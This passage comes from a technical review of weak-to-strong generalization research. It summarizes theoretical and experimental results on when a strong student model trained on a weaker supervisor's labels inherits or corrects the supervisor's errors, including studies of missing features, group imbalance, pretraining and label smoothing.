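The number had a strong rank correlation with the student's error in all three experiments. For the Qwen student, the reported correlation is the best of 98 combinations of settings tried on each dataset, but even the worst combination gave about 0.6. Among the smaller supervisors, the number predicted the student's error much better than supervisor size did. However, supervisors with richer representations also make fewer mistakes, so some of the correlation may reflect their general quality rather than the kind of error they make. The number is also a worst case over all possible labels, so it can't show whether the student will copy the supervisor's errors on a particular task.

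### Missing features and too little data

A supervisor can be wrong because it lacks a feature it needs or because it had too few examples to learn to use its features well. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes both causes together in linear regression, where supervisor and student each learn by gradient descent, using each example once.

When the supervisor lacks a feature that the student could have used, the student has extra error compared with training on true labels, and no number of weak labels removes it. The part of the true rule that the supervisor can't represent has a component that the student could have represented, and the extra error is half that component's squared length. For the noisy supervisor in the example from Xue and colleagues, this gives 0.08. It matches the earlier figure of 0.16 because Wu and colleagues define risk as half the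 squared error.

Stopping the student's training early filters out some of the supervisor's errors from limited data. Gradient descent first learns the directions in which the student's features vary most. The student inherits the supervisor's error in full in the directions it has learned, but only a small fraction of it in the others. Stopping too early leaves part of the task unlearned, so the best stopping point comes earlier when a few leading directions are enough for the task.

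Wu and colleagues prove that a student with enough weak labels will outperform its supervisor on average. However, the theorem assumes that both models can represent the task fully and that the task lies in a few leading directions. It therefore covers only errors that come from training on limited data, not those caused by missing features. Their experiments on estimating people's ages from photographs support the second assumption. During weak-to-strong training, the student's weights were concentrated in a few directions, and models that did better on the task needed fewer directions to keep 90% of their performance.

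The distinction helps explain why two papers seem to disagree about whether supervisor and student should have similar features. In the formula of Xue and colleagues, the supervisor is missing features, so giving it more of the student's features reduces the error that the student copies. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) finds that the student gains more when the two models' features are less alike. The supervisor in that paper already has every feature the task needs, so its errors come from noisy training data, and a student with different features can't reproduce as much of that noise.

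### Groups in the wrong proportions

Liu and colleagues study supervisors whose mistakes depend on which group an example belongs to. In Waterbirds, one of their image datasets, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a model can rely on the background to tell them apart. The minority group is the 5% of the original training images that show waterbirds over land or landbirds over water.

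Their theory also uses features rather than a graph. The supervisor has features for the bird and for how the bird's appearance combines with the background. The supervisor's fitted rule is most reliable near the average background in its training data. A student that lacks those background features can learn only one rule for the bird, which is the supervisor's rule at the average background of the student's data. If the two averages differ, the student learns the supervisor's rule at a point where it is less reliable.

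Let l be the minority group's share of the supervisor's labelled data, u its share of the student's data and t its share of the test data. R is the squared distance between the groups relative to the spread within them, and p is one more than the number of background features the supervisor uses. With unlimited weak labels and no background features in common, the errors are proportional to

- supervisor: p + (t − l)²R
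- student: 1 + (u − l)²R.

With p = 3, R = 40, l = 0.4 and t = 0.5, the supervisor's error is 3.4. The student's error is 1 if u is also 0.4, but 4.6 if u is 0.1. In the second case, the student does worse than its supervisor no matter how many weak labels it gets.

The experiments used four image datasets and up to ten pairs of frozen pretrained networks, and trained only the classification layer. When the supervisor's data were balanced, adding minority images to the student's data helped. When the supervisor had trained on the original, unbalanced data, the student outperformed it on all four datasets if its own data were equally unbalanced. This advantage shrank as the student's data became more balanced, and since the supervisor stayed the same, balancing the data made the student less accurate.

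Liu and colleagues don't measure connectivity, but the graph offers a plausible explanation. If the supervisor mislabels photographs of waterbirds on land, each additional one adds another wrong label to the same connected group, so more such data would reinforce the error instead of averaging it out.

One remedy is to retrain the student on the inputs it is most confident about, using a loss that penalizes it less for confidently rejecting a weak label. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of networks, datasets and group proportions. When the supervisor's data was unbalanced and the student's was balanced, the selection removed minority images disproportionately, which brought the student's group proportions closer to the supervisor's. In this setting on Waterbirds, retraining on all the images lowered accuracy by 4.8 points compared with the full method, while using the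 ordinary loss lowered it by only one point. Accuracy on the worst group also generally improved, so discarding many minority images evidently did not harm performance on the minority group.

### How much pretraining does the student need?

A poorly pretrained student has no useful directions for filtering errors. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this with a label that depends on a single direction in the input. Pretraining finds the direction in which unlabelled inputs vary most, much as spectral pretraining finds leading eigenvectors. If that direction is close enough to the one the label depends on, training on weak labels moves it closer until the error reaches a floor. A student that starts from a random direction learns almost nothing about a difficult concept, even from true labels, when the number of examples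 grows only in proportion to the number of input coordinates.

Part of the floor comes from the size of the training steps. The rest is proportional to φ², where φ limits how far the average training signal from weak labels can differ from the one true labels would give. Consistent label errors add to φ because they change the average signal, whereas random noise that averages to zero does not. The same kind of errors survive in the graph analysis, though this model has no graph of inputs.

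For three common activation functions, the theorem guarantees success only when training starts within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the true direction, whereas simulations succeeded from up to about 50 degrees. The theorem bounds the student's error but does not compare that bound with the supervisor's error. The student has the same mathematical form as its supervisor, so it could fit the weak labels perfectly by copying the supervisor exactly. In simulations, students that had overtaken the supervisor slowly drifted back towards its level as training continued.

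The overfitting that Xue and colleagues describe is harmless because the student fits the wrong labels with random features specific to each training input, which don't affect predictions on other inputs. This drift occurs because the student instead changes the one direction that determines every prediction.

Yao and colleagues also tested 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different points in pretraining. They froze each version and trained a linear layer on it to judge which responses are harmless or helpful, using labels from a one-billion-parameter supervisor. The earliest students, including about the first 15 versions of Pythia, did not outperform the supervisor. Later students did, and their accuracy then levelled off and fluctuated.

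A linear probe's accuracy on a version predicted how well that version would learn from weak labels, with an R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on the harmlessness task. Pretraining loss was a weaker predictor. Some of this correlation is expected, because both measurements fit a linear layer to the same frozen features. The rise during pretraining is stronger evidence that a student's ability to overcome weak labels depends on its representation as well as the training method.

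### Letting the features change

The theories so far keep the student's features fixed or reduce them to one direction. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a two-layer network that learns its features from weak labels. The true reward is a sum over several tasks, each of which depends on one direction. The student's pretraining identifies the small subspace that contains each task's direction, but not the direction itself. The supervisor is a small network that specializes in one task.

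They prove that the student finds the target direction, and that the number of examples it needs depends on the size of the subspace, not on the much larger number of input coordinates. The supervisor's errors and the share of training inputs that belong to other tasks limit the student's accuracy. The student also keeps its features for the other tasks, as long as those tasks have enough neurons relative to their weight in the reward. In a simulation with 1,024 input coordinates and 128-dimensional subspaces, suitable neurons reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the target direction, where 1 is perfect. Neurons for the other task stayed at about 1.0.

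On this account, the student surpasses its supervisor because it can still do tasks the supervisor never learned. Awano and Suzuki don't show that it corrects the supervisor's mistakes on the target task. They also assume those mistakes are small, so their result doesn't contradict the earlier example, in which consistent wrong labels erased the distinction between red cubes and red spheres.

By comparison, ordinary fine-tuning on true labels overwrote the features for the other task. In the simulation, the neurons for that task reached an alignment of about 0.8 with the target direction before the target neurons had finished learning. But the weakly supervised student trained mostly on inputs from the target subspace, while ordinary fine-tuning used inputs from the whole space, so the comparison doesn't show that weak labels alter a representation less than true ones do.

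### Smoothing weak labels over a graph

Of these six works, only *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) builds a graph of inputs. It connects questions by the similarity of their embeddings in the student model. This is a graph of the available data, as in classic label propagation, not an augmentation graph.

Before smoothing, the method trains the student to estimate whether it knows the answer to a question. If the estimate is above 0.8, the student's own answer replaces the weak label. For every other question x, the new label is

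0.9 × (weak label of x) + 0.1 × (weighted average of the labels in the batch),

where questions with more similar embeddings get more weight. Labels are probabilities between 0 and 1, so smoothing can raise a label by at most 0.1. It can move a label from below 1/2 to above it only if the supervisor had already given at least 0.44. Smoothing can therefore reverse uncertain errors but only soften confident ones.

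With Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor and Qwen-14B as the student, accuracy in percent on three question-answering datasets was:

| Training | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 83.80 | 78.92 | 79.13 |
| Student, weak labels | 88.10 | 80.85 | 81.37 |
| Student, full method | 90.60 | 83.39 | 83.85 |
| Full method without smoothing | 90.23 | 83.11 | 83.12 |
| Full method without the student's own answers | 89.86 | 82.28 | 81.36 |
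| Student, true labels | 93.40 | 89.91 | 89.72 |

Smoothing added 0.3 to 0.7 points, about what one would expect from such a small adjustment. With smoothing, the student closed more of the gap between the supervisor and a student trained on true labels, going from 67% to 71% on SciQ and from 38% to 45% on CosmosQA. Using the student's own answers added more, 0.7 to 2.5 points.

The distinction between scattered and grouped errors also applies to this graph. If a question has a wrong label but its neighbours have correct ones, smoothing moves its label toward the correct one. If the supervisor has made the same mistake on all the neighbours, their average is also wrong, and only the student's own answers can provide evidence against it. The method uses a classifier trained on true labels from a different dataset to determine when to trust those answers, so part of the method's advantage comes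 from information that the weak supervisor did not provide.
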